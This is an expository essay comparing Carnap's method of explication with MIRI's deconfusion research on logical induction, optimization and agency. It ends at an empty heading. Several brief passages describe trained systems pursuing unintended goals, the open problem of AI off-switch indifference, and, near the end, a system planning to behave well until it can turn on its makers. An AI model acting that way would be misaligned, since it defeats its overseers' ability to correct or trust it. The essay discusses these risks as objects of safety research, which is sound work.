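# Carnap's explication and MIRI's deconfusion research on agency

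## Carnap's explication, MIRI's deconfusion and the written record linking them

Explication is a philosophical method for replacing a vague concept with a more exact one that better serves a stated purpose. Rudolf Carnap (1891–1970), a German-born philosopher and a leading member of the Vienna Circle, wrote the classic description of the method in 1950. In 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, called the aim of its research "deconfusion". MIRI was then working on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that reliably pursue the aims their makers intend. Its researchers had come to think that nobody, themselves included, could yet say clearly what words such as "optimization" and "alignment" mean.

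Carnap's explication and MIRI's deconfusion look alike. Both start with a word that works well enough in ordinary talk but fails when much depends on it, and both aim to replace it with a piece of exact theory. Philosophers have long argued about what such a replacement achieves and how to judge it, and their arguments apply directly to MIRI's research if that research is explication under another name. Whether MIRI took anything from Carnap is a separate question, and documents provide only part of the answer.

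### How an explication proceeds

In *Logical Foundations of Probability*, Carnap (1950) wanted an exact account of what scientists mean when they say that the evidence confirms a theory or makes it probable. Scientists used such phrases every day and understood one another, but they had no exact definition of them. Before turning to that problem, Carnap spent much of the first chapter on explication, the general task of replacing an inexact concept with an exact one. He called the inexact concept the explicandum and its exact replacement the explicatum. The explicandum may come from everyday speech or from an earlier stage of a science.

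A question that calls for an explication can't be put in exact terms, because it contains the inexact concept itself. If it could be, no explication would be needed. By contrast, the questions of what the product of 3 and 5 is and what happens when an electric current passes through water are put in exact terms and can be expected to have exact answers. Carnap concluded from this difference that it makes no good sense to call a proposed explicatum right or wrong. One can ask only how satisfactory it is, and whether it is more satisfactory than a rival.

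Carnap thought the wording of the question matters, and he made clarification the first step of explication. The explicandum, in his English wording as De Benedetto (2023) quotes it, "should be made as clear as possible by informal explanations and examples". For Carnap, it is clear enough when the listener can predict how the speaker would apply the term in most simple, ordinary cases. In one of his examples, a speaker explains that by "salt" she means the stuff in the kitchen and not the wide class of compounds that chemists call salts. This only fixes what she wants to explicate, and the explication comes when someone offers "sodium chloride". Similarly, a logician can say that he means "true" as people apply it to statements and reports, not as in "true friend", before he offers Alfred Tarski's formal definition of truth. Carnap complained that philosophers often skip this step and start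 answering questions like "What is causality?" or "What is consciousness?" without checking that the term is clear enough.

The second step is to give exact rules for using the explicatum, such as a definition. These rules must connect it to a well-constructed system of scientific concepts. Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, argues against the common belief that Carnap required a formal language for this step. Carnap's favourite example, from zoology, uses plain words, and he accepted rules looser than a strict definition.

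Carnap also warns that some authors thought they had explicated probability when they had only written down axioms for it. In his example from arithmetic, Giuseppe Peano's axioms yield all the usual formulas, but infinitely many different structures satisfy them, and the axioms leave open what "5" means when someone counts five fingers on a hand. Gottlob Frege's definitions of the numbers in terms of logic fix that meaning, so Carnap counts Frege's work as an explication and Peano's as a formalization that still lacks an interpretation.

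### The four criteria

If no explicatum is correct, a scientist needs other grounds for choosing one. Carnap gave four, all matters of degree: similarity to the explicandum, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. According to *Methodology*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Carnap, he did not mean the list to be exhaustive or to set necessary and sufficient conditions.

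An explicatum is similar enough when people can use it in most of the cases where they used the explicandum before. Carnap allowed large differences between the two. Before zoology, "fish" meant roughly an animal that lives in water, so whales and seals were fish. Zoologists replaced this concept with a narrower one, which Carnap calls "Piscis" to distinguish it from the old one. A Piscis is a cold-blooded vertebrate that lives in water and breathes through gills, which excludes whales and seals. Carnap denied that zoologists had refuted an old belief that whales are fish, because the belief was true in the old sense of the word. They had changed a rule of language, although discoveries about animals gave them the reason to do so.

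Zoologists could have chosen an equally exact concept that kept whales and seals and stayed closer to ordinary usage. They preferred Piscis because cold-blooded vertebrates with gills have much more in common than animals that live in water do, so there are more general statements to make about them. This advantage, which Carnap calls fruitfulness, outweighed the loss of similarity to the ordinary concept. A concept is fruitful to the extent that it figures in general statements, which are empirical laws if the concept is about the world and theorems if it belongs to logic.

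Carnap's main example of growing exactness is heat. "Warm" sorts things into kinds, "warmer" compares them, and "temperature" assigns them numbers. Each step allows finer descriptions and stronger laws, and people come to trust the new concept over the old one when the two conflict. Suppose a man enters the same moderately heated room twice, first from an overheated room and then from the cold. The room feels warmer the second time, though the thermometer gives the same reading. He concludes that he was mistaken about the room, not that temperature is a poor explicatum. When two bodies feel alike but the thermometer shows a small difference, people again trust the thermometer. One could define temperature so that bodies which feel alike always have the same temperature. This would be closer to the explicandum, but both the definition and the laws would be more complicated. Simplicity is therefore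 a reason to keep the usual definition, though Carnap ranks it last and uses it only to choose between concepts that otherwise do about equally well.

Exactness alone does little to make a concept fruitful. Carnap mentions psychologists who defined a quantity precisely by describing the tests that measure it, looked for laws connecting it with other quantities, found none, and dropped the concept as unfruitful. He adds that temperature would also have been dropped if no important law had contained it. The comparative concept "warmer" might still have been useful in that case, so the failure of a numerical explicatum is no reason to give up on the explicandum.

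### What MIRI means by deconfusion

MIRI published its first research agenda in 2014, on what it called agent foundations, the mathematical study of reasoning, decision and goals in idealized agents. One of its main concerns became embedded agency, in which an agent is part of the world it reasons about, is smaller than that world, and has to reason about itself too. To many outsiders this work seemed remote from the safety of any real AI system. *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* explains what the mathematics was for. The post was published under the name of Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, but several staff members wrote parts of it. They wanted to clear up confusions so that whoever later built a well-aligned system could see the problem clearly. They did not expect solutions to these mathematical problems to tell anyone directly how to build one.

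MIRI defines deconfusion as making people able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". Soares's first example is infinity. At ten, he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if one subtracted infinity from both sides, which seems to give 8 = 0. He thinks the best mathematicians of 1700 were no less confused. By twenty he was no longer confused, because he had learned concepts that Georg Cantor and other mathematicians developed after 1700. On Cantor's account, two collections have the same size if their members can be paired off with none left over. Adding eight members to an infinite collection does not change its size, and subtraction is not defined in general for infinite sizes, so one cannot subtract infinity from both sides to get 8 = 0. Soares's lesson is that he did not need to be a better mathematician than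 the best of 1700, because he could learn what others had since worked out.

Cantor's definition would be a good example of what Carnap calls an explicatum, in this case for the everyday notion of "how many". Cantor's ordinal numbers are a second explicatum of the same notion. They take order into account, so 8 plus infinity is still infinity, while infinity plus 8 is larger. Carnap's method allows both, since, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, several explicata of one concept can coexist for different purposes.

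The other examples in the 2018 update come from physics and ancient mathematics. Michael Faraday discovered a wide array of electromagnetic effects using an intuition he could convey only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read Faraday and expressed the content in three lines of equations. Archimedes did useful work on calculus problems long before calculus existed. MIRI argues that in both cases the field began to build quickly only when formal statements let researchers pass the intuition on accurately. MIRI compared its own current work to Faraday's journal, and gave this as one reason for keeping most of it unpublished until someone could distil it. These examples are all successes, but formalizing an intuition can also produce nothing useful, as it did for Carnap's psychologists.

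The concepts that troubled MIRI were harder to pin down than infinity. The chess computer Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo reason about a board, not the world, which seems to be one reason nobody needs to worry that they will take over, however much computing power they have. So some dangers appear to arise only when a system is "reasoning about the real world". Soares tries to say what that means. It cannot require considering the true physical description of the universe, because ancient people reasoned well without the idea that there is one. Perhaps the system has to build small models of all of reality, but then someone must explain why a hunter-gatherer's picture of a forest full of spirits counts as such a model and a chessboard does not. Soares suspects that even these questions are confused, and sums up by saying that "precisely naming a problem is half the battle".

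Here he collects clear cases that fit the concept and clear cases that don't, then tests rough formulas against them, as Carnap asked philosophers to do before defining anything. Carnap gave this preliminary step little explicit attention and saw constructing the explicatum as the main work, whereas MIRI put at least half of its effort into the first step.

The two also measure success differently. Carnap looks for laws and theorems that contain the new concept. The MIRI writers were pleased with logical induction, their method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted, less because of any particular theorem than because a few years earlier they could not write down any theory of the subject. They conceded that for the time being the case for such progress rested mostly on abstract argument, with little support from working demonstrations. Feeling less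 confused is a weaker check than Carnap's because researchers can be wrong about it, whereas a concept that enters no laws has visibly failed.

### Looking for Carnap in MIRI's accounts of its method

The closest thing to explication in MIRI's earlier writing is *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering*, a 2013 post by Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director. It uses the study of causality to illustrate a path that he thought research on safe AI would have to follow. Philosophers argued for centuries about how anyone can learn what causes what, and some of them made ideas such as probability and counterfactuals more precise. In the 1990s Judea Pearl and others showed mathematically that one can sometimes infer causes from data without an experiment. Engineers then wrote software that does this in seconds.

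Muehlhauser placed MIRI's own problems at various points along this path. One was how an AI system could rewrite itself and keep its goals. Researchers had turned toy versions of this problem into mathematics, and he stressed that they did so to gain insight and did not claim to have solved the philosophical problem. He worried most about the step from philosophy to mathematics. He wrote that people are fairly good at turning mathematics into engineering but much worse at turning philosophy into mathematics "without leaving anything out". His example was Solomonoff induction, an idealized mathematical rule for predicting data, which some sophisticated thinkers had taken for a complete solution to the problem of inductive inference. He thought it fell short for subtle reasons, and that a mistake of that kind could be fatal in the design of a self-improving AI.

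Muehlhauser's middle step is explication, though he doesn't call it that. But he treats whatever the mathematics leaves out as a likely error, whereas Carnap accepted that the zoologists' definition of fish left out whales. How much a definition can acceptably leave out becomes a pressing question when the concept is corrigibility, an AI system's disposition to accept correction.

Carnap is also missing from the precedents MIRI chose for itself in 2018. Besides Cantor, Faraday, Maxwell and Archimedes, the 2018 update lists the reworking of Newton's laws into Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, Cauchy's overhaul of real analysis, the slow acceptance of complex numbers, and the development of formal foundations for mathematics. These are achievements of mathematicians and physicists. The last comes nearest to Carnap because it includes Frege's definitions of the numbers, which Carnap held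 up as a model explication. But the update does not discuss philosophers' accounts of what Frege had done.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, described its method twice in 2016. The first description is an email appended to *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares 2016), a reply to experts who had assessed several MIRI papers for a funder. Yudkowsky wrote that progress in AI safety mostly looks like progress in conceptual clarity. At the lowest stage, people joke that it might be dangerous to hold an AI's off switch. At the next, they see that making an AI indifferent to whether someone uses the switch is an open technical problem. Stuart Armstrong's first proposal for doing this failed completely, but Yudkowsky counted it as a large advance over the joke. He expected most of the benefit to come from stating problems so clearly that others recognize them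 as unsolved, which is the same idea as the "half the battle" remark two years later.

The second description comes from *Executable philosophy* (Yudkowsky 2016), which uses the name for philosophy meant for use in designing AI. Such philosophy has to produce answers within years or decades, and its terms have to be useful in writing programs. A programmer knows that twenty pages analysing the goodness of a chess move in terms of which moves are "better" bring nobody closer to a chess program. Carnap would call this requirement on terms a demand for exactness, with computer programs as the target system. Yudkowsky also has a counterpart to Carnap's similarity requirement, telling the philosopher to check whether a proposed solution has merely "chopped off all the interesting parts of the problem".

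The rest of the method has no counterpart in Carnap. Faced with a puzzle such as free will, Yudkowsky asks which process in the brain produces the feeling of puzzlement. That question must have an answer even if "free will" stands for nothing coherent, and the inquiry ends when the issue no longer feels confusing. He contrasts this with conventional philosophy, which in his account tries to define terms clearly and then weighs the arguments for every position. This description would put Carnap on the conventional side, since he also tried to supply clear terms, although he shared Yudkowsky's suspicion that many old problems arise from the way people put them. A reader commenting on *Executable philosophy*, Arbital's copy of the same text, asked what was wrong with defining terms and saw parallels with conceptual analysis, the attempt to state what an existing concept means, but did not mention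 explication.

None of these four MIRI accounts of its own method contains Carnap's name or the word "explication", and the reference list of Soares's comments has no work by Carnap. Other accounts may cite him, and he could have influenced MIRI through teaching or conversation without being cited. MIRI's researchers did know of his 1950 book, since their paper on logical induction cites it for a condition on probabilities.

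Other AI researchers have used Carnap's method openly. Pei Wang's "On Defining Artificial Intelligence" (2019) uses Carnap's four criteria to compare definitions of intelligence, and Joseph Chen applied Carnap's criteria in January 2026. The field's customs therefore don't keep researchers from mentioning explication when they have it in mind, so MIRI's silence is mild evidence that its staff were not thinking of it.

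*Conceptual Engineering*, a 2020 post on LessWrong, the web forum where many of MIRI's researchers and readers met, suggests the same. It introduces the current name for the deliberate improvement of concepts, a field in which philosophers now commonly place explication. Its author believed that the idea "hasn't yet been discussed to any meaningful extent on this board", and dated the field's origins to papers of the 1990s, some forty years after Carnap's chapter. The remark about the forum is one person's impression, but it carries some weight because the author knew the forum's earlier arguments about words and philosophy well, including Yudkowsky's and Muehlhauser's.

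The connection appeared later, outside MIRI's own statements. *62. On Conceptual Engineering* (2025), a personal blog post, presents agent foundations as a reason to take up conceptual engineering. It argues that anyone who wants to constrain the behaviour of very powerful agents must first understand agents in general, and that there is no settled account of what an agent is. *A hermeneutic net for agency*, an essay on method, recommends a preliminary analysis that gathers examples, intuitions, existing formal concepts and desiderata (the properties a satisfactory concept should have), and looks for inconsistencies among them. This analysis is a more laborious form of Carnap's clarification step. It prepares whole families of concepts together, so that work on "flaw" and "self" is available when someone turns to corrigibility.

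The shared model of mathematics and logic explains the resemblance between explication and deconfusion at least as well as borrowing does. Carnap drew on the mathematician Karl Menger, who had defined dimension in topology and written about the purpose of such definitions. Carnap's examples also include Frege on number and Tarski on truth. MIRI's writers admired Cantor, Cauchy and the founders of mathematical logic. Anyone who studies how mathematicians made number, continuity or infinity exact, and then tries to do the same for another vague concept, is likely to arrive at something close to explication without having read Carnap.

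## Probability for mathematical claims

Carnap wrote *Logical Foundations of Probability* to explicate the concept of the support that evidence gives to a hypothesis. MIRI's logical induction deals with a related concept, the confidence a mathematician can reasonably have in a statement before anyone has proved or refuted it. Carnap and MIRI each arrived at a definition that assigns numbers between 0 and 1, and each needed reasons for accepting those numbers over others. These similarities make logical induction the easiest part of MIRI's work to compare with an explication.

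### Carnap's confirmation function

Carnap thought that scientists use "probability" for two different concepts. One is frequency. The probability that an American has blood group A, for example, is the fraction of Americans who have it. *Statistical and Inductive Probability* (Carnap, 1955) contrasts this with a juror who thinks the defendant very probably innocent. The evidence may fit no other person, so the juror has no frequency to go by. She means that the evidence strongly supports innocence. Carnap called this support degree of confirmation, and held that logic alone determines it once the hypothesis and the evidence are fixed. Theorists had argued for decades over which concept was the real one. Carnap thought science needed both, but frequency already had an elaborate mathematical theory, while most of the work on degree of confirmation remained to be done.

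Carnap's definition starts from a simple formal language with names for individuals and words for their properties. A state-description lists the properties each individual has and lacks, which describes one complete way the world could be. Carnap spreads a total weight of 1 over the state-descriptions, and the choice of weights determines how strongly given evidence confirms a hypothesis. To calculate this, one adds up the weights of the state-descriptions in which both the evidence and the hypothesis hold, then divides by the total weight of those in which the evidence holds.

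The smallest useful case has two individuals, a and b, and one property, P.

| State-description | Carnap's weight | Equal weight |
|---|---|---|
| a and b are both P | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| a is P, b is not | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| b is P, a is not | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| neither is P | 1/3 | 1/4 |

Carnap (1945), in *On Inductive Logic*, gives the same weight to each possible number of individuals with a property. With two individuals, a and b, and one property, P, that number can be two, one or none, so each gets 1/3. Exactly one individual can have P in two ways, so each of these gets 1/6. If a turns out to be P, the remaining cases are that both are P and that only a is P, with a combined weight of 1/2. The confirmation of "b is P" is therefore 1/3 divided by 1/2, or 2/3, up from 1/2 before the observation.

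Equal weights, which look more natural, give 1/4 divided by 1/2, which is 1/2 again, so the observation has changed nothing. Even if a hundred individuals have all turned out to be P, equal weights still give 1/2 for the next one, while Carnap's weights give 101/102. Carnap rejected equal weights for this reason, though Charles Sanders Peirce and Ludwig Wittgenstein had both proposed them.

Carnap wrote that only the consequences of his definition could justify his choice of weights, which is how one would expect him to defend an explicatum. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, these consequences include plausible rules for reasoning from a population to a sample, from one sample to another, and by analogy. He never claimed that the resulting function was the best possible explicatum, and by 1952 he had described infinitely many others that also allow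 learning from experience.

The function also had consequences that were hard to accept. Its values depend on the vocabulary. For example, the hypothesis that four balls are all white starts at 1/5 if the language distinguishes only blue and white, and at 1/15 if it divides blue into dark and light. Carnap had to settle on one division in advance. The function can also assign probability 0 to a universal law about infinitely many individuals, no matter how many instances people observe. Carnap's answer was to measure the support for the law's next instance instead.

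### Why coherent beliefs leave no room for conjecture

In Carnap's system, every logical truth has the maximum confirmation of 1 whatever the evidence, as the ordinary laws of probability require. In *Explication of Inductive Probability* (2010), Maher defends one of Carnap's later systems and proves from its basic axioms that anything the evidence logically implies has probability 1. This is harmless when we ask how observations support a theory about birds or dice, but it rules out what mathematicians mean when they call an unproved statement probable.

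*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) starts from that use of the word. One of its examples is the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly 2. There was much evidence for it but no proof. When Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gap between primes, the MIRI researchers felt inclined to believe the conjecture more strongly and wanted to know how much more strongly they should.

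Their question concerns logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from facts one already knows. Suppose someone knows which program a computer is running but not what it will output. If the output depends on a coin toss she did not see, thinking won't tell her the answer. But if the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd, she could find the answer without observing anything, and is uncertain only because she hasn't done the calculation.

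Probability theory doesn't allow this second kind of uncertainty. One of its laws is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Then "the digit is a 7" is a mathematical truth, and every statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2". A reasoner who obeys the laws of probability must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, the reasoner must be equally sure of that. Either way, a sensible estimate of 10 percent violates the law. The statistician I. J. Good had noticed the problem by 1950, the year Carnap's book came out. Later writers suggested suspending the law until someone proves the implication, but this doesn't determine which probabilities a reasoner should use in the meantime.

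### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit

Garrabrant and colleagues based their answer on an older argument about betting. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti had defended the laws of probability by showing that anyone who breaks them will accept a combination of bets that is certain to lose, known as a Dutch book. This standard is too strict for a reasoner with limited time, because a bookmaker can construct such a combination whenever he knows a mathematical fact that she doesn't. The MIRI researchers kept the idea but limited what the bookmaker can compute.

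A reasoner's probabilities for mathematical statements can be modeled as prices in a market that opens every day. A share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner posts a price for every statement and must buy or sell at that price, so a price of 75 cents expresses a probability of 75 percent. As the market runs, a slow process, such as a program that searches for proofs, adds to a list of proved statements. A trader is a rule that takes the day's number and the history of prices and returns orders to buy and sell. It is efficient if the time taken to prepare its strategy for day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n.

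Many statements will never be proved or refuted, so the value of a trader's shares needs a definition. On each day, the shares have one value for each way of assigning true or false to statements that is consistent, by elementary logic, with the proofs found so far. A trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, are bounded below but not above. The logical induction criterion requires that no efficient trader exploit the market. Any computable sequence of prices that meets this criterion is a logical inductor.

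Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share every day. The trader risks only a limited sum before the proof appears. After that, every new share costs 50 cents and is worth a dollar, so the trader's profits grow without limit and the prices fail the criterion.

The digits of pi show how the criterion produces a probability that is neither 0 nor 1. If shares in "the nth digit of pi is a 7" sell for 50 cents for every large n, a trader can gain about 40 cents a share on average by selling them, because it collects 50 cents on each and pays out a dollar on about one in ten. It can keep its losses bounded by staking only a small part of its wealth at a time and waiting to learn the digit before it sells again. Selling also makes money at any price that stays well above 10 cents, and buying makes money if the price stays well below, so the price must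 approach 10 cents, provided that no efficient method predicts the digits better than chance.

Logical inductors also learn to recognize truths before they are proved. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof that it does. Running the program proves this for any particular input, but may take an enormous time. A trader could buy a share in each such statement whenever its price is below 95 cents, wait for the run to finish, and make at least 5 cents. To prevent this, the market must eventually price the statement about the nth input close to a dollar by day n, however much longer the run takes. The MIRI researchers compare this to G. H. Hardy's trust in Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced formulas without proofs. After verifying enough of them, Hardy had reason to believe the next ones before he checked them.

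It isn't obvious that any prices can satisfy the criterion, because the traders react to the prices. The hardest case is a sentence that states that its own price is below 50 cents. Buyers profit if the price is below 50 cents, because the sentence is then true, and sellers profit otherwise. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would profit at any price. The definition therefore requires each trader's orders to change continuously with the prices, so a trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between. With this restriction, Garrabrant and colleagues could write an algorithm that merges more and more traders into one and looks each day for prices that give the combined trader nothing to gain. They proved that such a computable logical inductor exists for every proof-finding process.

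### Seventeen desiderata and one criterion

When they began, the MIRI researchers did not know what would count as a satisfactory theory of logical uncertainty. Using what they call a common tactic, they listed seventeen properties that, intuitively, a good reasoner should have. They took most of these from earlier work by philosophers, logicians and statisticians, and looked for connections and conflicts among them. The list serves the same purpose as Carnap's clarification step, although Carnap relied mainly on examples and the list consists of general conditions. The researchers did not endorse every property equally, and doubted, for instance, whether a good reasoner who knows something must always know that she knows it.

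| Result | Desiderata |
|---|---|
| Built in | The method is computable (1); no one can run a Dutch book against the reasoner in practice (12) |
| Proved from the criterion | Coherence in the limit and approximate coherence before it, learning of statistical patterns, calibration, two bans on unfounded certainty, prediction as good as an ideal rule for data, approximate use of Bayes' theorem, knowledge of one's own beliefs, trust in one's future beliefs (2 to 11) |
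| Not met | Certainty about a universal claim after seeing all its instances (13); practical efficiency (14); choosing what to think about for the sake of a decision (15) |
| Unclear | Sensible answers about impossible cases (16); credit to new theories for explaining old evidence (17) |

Garrabrant and colleagues take the second row as evidence that their criterion captures part of good reasoning about mathematics. This is reasonable, since several writers had proposed these properties separately over half a century, and a badly chosen rule about betting would be unlikely to imply all of them. But the proofs concern formal versions of the desiderata, which often hold only in the limit or with errors that shrink very slowly. The researchers concede that there is ample room to disagree about how well their algorithm achieves some of the desiderata.

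The seventeen cannot all hold together. The logician Haim Gaifman proposed in 1964 that a reasoner who sees more and more instances of a universal claim, until she has seen them all, should approach certainty about it. No computable method whose beliefs become coherent in the limit can satisfy this condition. A sentence about its own price shows why. Mathematical sentences can refer to prices because a computation produces them. Suppose the price of a sentence A settles towards some limit. Then from some day on the price stays below 2/3, or from some day on it stays above 1/3, or both. Let A state that its price starts to stay below 2/3 no later than it starts to stay above 1/3, counting "never" as later than any day. Let B state that A's price starts to stay above 1/3 first. Exactly one of A and B is true.

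Suppose A is true. Then there is a day N from which the price of A is always below 2/3. This is a universal claim, and one can check each instance by computing a price, so Gaifman's condition makes the reasoner certain of it in the end. Together with a finite number of further price checks, the claim implies A, so a coherent reasoner must also become certain of A, which is impossible while the price of A stays below 2/3. Now suppose B is true. By the same reasoning, the price of B approaches 1. Since A and B exclude each other, the price of A must then approach 0, which contradicts the fact that it stays above 1/3.

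Logical induction gives up Gaifman's condition. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account of the work, states that the limiting probability of a sentence is below 1 whenever the background theory can't prove it. One example is the consistency of Peano arithmetic, a standard theory of the whole numbers. This is the universal claim that no proof in the theory ends in a contradiction, and one can check any given proof. But Kurt Gödel showed that the theory cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. A logical inductor that relies on Peano arithmetic will therefore assign this claim a probability that stays below 1 even in the limit, which seems acceptable for a reasoner that gets its certainty from proofs. Carnap's function has a similar limitation. Hilary Putnam proved in 1963 that for any confirmation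 function that is computable in a certain sense, as Carnap's is, there is a computable hypothesis that the function never comes to accept, even if every observation agrees with it.

In MIRI's paper, Garrabrant and colleagues trace their ban on unfounded certainty to section 53 of the 1962 edition of Carnap's book. Under the ban, a reasoner must not be stuck at probability 0 on a statement that nobody has disproved, or at 1 on a statement that nobody has proved. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, section 53 is where Carnap requires the axioms of probability. A closer match is regularity, which the encyclopedia mentions among the conditions in his fifth chapter. Regularity gives every state-description a weight above 0, so the reasoner excludes no logical possibility in advance. However, it rules out certainty only about statements that logic leaves open. Logic settles a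 true statement about a digit of pi, so Carnap would give it probability 1 before anyone had calculated the digit. The MIRI researchers had to replace "logically true" with "proved" to get their own condition. They also list Carnap's book among the works that shaped Bayesian probability theory. Both citations concern his mathematics of probability, not his method of explication.

### Logical induction as an explicatum

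Logical induction is as exact as any definition in mathematics. It is also fruitful. Carnap measured the fruitfulness of a logical concept by the number of theorems that contain it, and besides the results in the table, the researchers proved that the price of every statement converges. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. Carnap argued for his own function in much the same way, by deriving familiar patterns of inference from a single definition.

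Simplicity is harder to judge, because the criterion fits in one sentence but that sentence depends on several pages of definitions. The researchers made some choices in these definitions for convenience, such as the polynomial limit on the traders' computing time. A stricter limit would give cruder logical inductors that run faster.

The theory is weakest on similarity. It matches mathematical judgement about long sequences of related statements, such as those about the digits of pi, but gives little guidance on a single conjecture at a given time. Replacing a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days with arbitrary ones still leaves a logical inductor. The criterion therefore does not determine how much Zhang's theorem should have raised anyone's confidence in the twin prime conjecture, the question that opened the paper. Carnap's function does return a definite number for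 any hypothesis and evidence in its language, though a different vocabulary would change it.

MIRI did not expect anyone to use the algorithm. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", and Nate Soares wrote in 2018 that machine-learning researchers were not using logical induction and were not supposed to. He thought writing the paper had made Garrabrant and colleagues less confused. It gave them what he called a clue, though not a full answer, about why people say "probably" about mathematics. He thought this mattered for AI because AI systems might reason about mathematics in the same way.

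The theorems are enough to make logical induction fruitful by Carnap's standard for logical concepts. But an explication serves a stated purpose, and MIRI's was to understand AI systems well enough to align them. The theorems serve that purpose only if they help someone describe or solve a problem about such systems, and in 2018 Soares could say little more than that he hoped they would.

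## Optimization and agency

MIRI's work on logical uncertainty produced a definition and a set of theorems. MIRI made less progress on optimization, although its account of the danger from AI depends on that concept. In MIRI's *2018 Update*, Nate Soares wrote that if someone pushed him to explain "optimization" and "aiming", he would have to be careful not to talk nonsense. He took this as a sign that he was still confused.

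Soares needed both words for an argument about training. Natural selection favored genes that spread, but it produced brains with goals that only correlate with spreading genes, which is why people use birth control. Developers who train an AI system to produce some result could likewise end up with a system that pursues something else. To prevent this, they would have to recognize an optimizer inside the system and know its goal. MIRI asked prospective recruits whether there is a loophole-free way to limit how much optimization happens inside an optimizer, which nobody can answer without a way to measure optimization.

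### An amount of optimization

Eliezer Yudkowsky had proposed a measure ten years earlier. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), he treats an optimizer as something that hits a small target in a large space of possibilities. To measure the target, one needs an ordering of the outcomes from worst to best and a weight for each outcome. One adds up the weights of all outcomes at least as good as the one reached and divides by the total weight. Then:

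optimization in bits = −log₂(share of outcomes at least as good as the one reached)

Optimization can be measured by the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one reached, with each halving of that share adding one bit. With 1,024 equally weighted outcomes and no ties, reaching the best one gives a share of 1/1,024, or 10 bits. Reaching the 256th best gives 1/4, or 2 bits, and reaching the worst gives 1, or 0 bits. This measure replaces a comparative concept with a quantitative one, as in Carnap's example of moving from "warmer" to "temperature".

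The score depends on both the ranking and the weights. If someone ranks the same outcomes in the opposite order, the outcome that scored 10 bits scores 0. If the order stays the same but the best outcome has half the total weight, reaching it scores only 1 bit. Yudkowsky wanted the weights to reflect how probable each outcome would be without an optimizer, but someone still has to decide what that means. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), which compares several proposed measures, makes this choice explicit by adding a default distribution over outcomes. This distribution can describe what happens if the agent does nothing or takes some default action, and the two can give different scores.

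Choosing the ordering is harder, because an observer usually doesn't know what a system prefers. A random-looking sequence of thirty coin flips scores 30 bits for a mind that wanted exactly that sequence. For Yudkowsky, a description of what a mind wants and how powerful it is must shorten the description of what one observes by more than its own length. The random-looking sequence fails this test because stating the preference takes as long as stating the sequence. A coin that always lands heads also fails, because "it always lands heads" is already simpler than any description of what the coin wants.

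One reader pointed out that a high score need not be evidence of an optimizer. If any optimizer in the area would have achieved at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome suggests that none was at work, even though chance would produce an outcome that good only once in 1,024 times. Another reader objected that the measure ignores how many attempts a search needs. Yudkowsky answered a similar complaint by saying that he meant to measure only the size of the target, not the effort spent reaching it.

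He conceded that nobody can calculate the measure for most real problems, but it connects with physics. Suppose a switch in an unknown position decides whether the world survives. Forcing it into the right position gains one bit of optimization, and the second law of thermodynamics requires shedding one bit of entropy elsewhere, for example as a photon of waste heat. This link to a physical law is some reason to call the measure fruitful in Carnap's sense.

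### Selection and control

Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher, thought there was a more fundamental problem than the choice of inputs. In *Selection vs Control* (2019), he argues that people use "optimization" for two kinds of process. He calls one of them selection. For example, an algorithm that searches for good neural network settings tries candidates one at a time, scores each, and outputs the best it has found. The candidates are explicitly available, trying bad ones does no harm, and one can compare the output with a randomly drawn candidate.

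His main example of control is a heat-seeking missile. It gets one flight, and every turn it makes affects where it can go next. Measuring how small a target it hit requires specifying where else it might have gone, and there is no agreed baseline for how a missile that isn't optimizing would fly. The missile may also have no explicit representation of its goal. The inputs to Yudkowsky's formula are therefore fairly objective for selection, but an observer has to supply them for control.

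The distinction affects which systems count as dangerous. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 work on optimizers that arise inside trained systems, counted something as an optimizer only if it searches internally for options that score well on an explicit objective. This rightly excludes a bottle cap, which keeps water in without searching for anything. But it also excludes plants, which achieve complex results in complex environments without an explicit target. Chess programs belong to both kinds, since they play each game only once but choose each move by search. Demski suspected that systems become agent-like somewhere before they use explicit search. He did not claim to have found the "one true distinction", and he saw safety reasons for studying both kinds. A system that searches explicitly might plan to behave well until it can safely turn on its makers, while a controller without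 search could do severe damage with no such plan.

Demski tried several ways to draw an exact boundary between selection and control, but found counterexamples. Selection usually gets better feedback than control, but many search algorithms get poor feedback, and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller. In selection, usually only the final result matters, whereas in control each step does. But evolution is plainly selection, and it has no separate trial phase in which failures have no consequences. By the end, Demski thought that the two terms might describe ways of analysing a system rather than kinds of system, and that he was probably still somewhat confused. His distinction is a preparatory step for optimization, like Carnap's separation of two concepts of probability before defining either, but Demski did not go on to give a definition.

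### Agents inside the world

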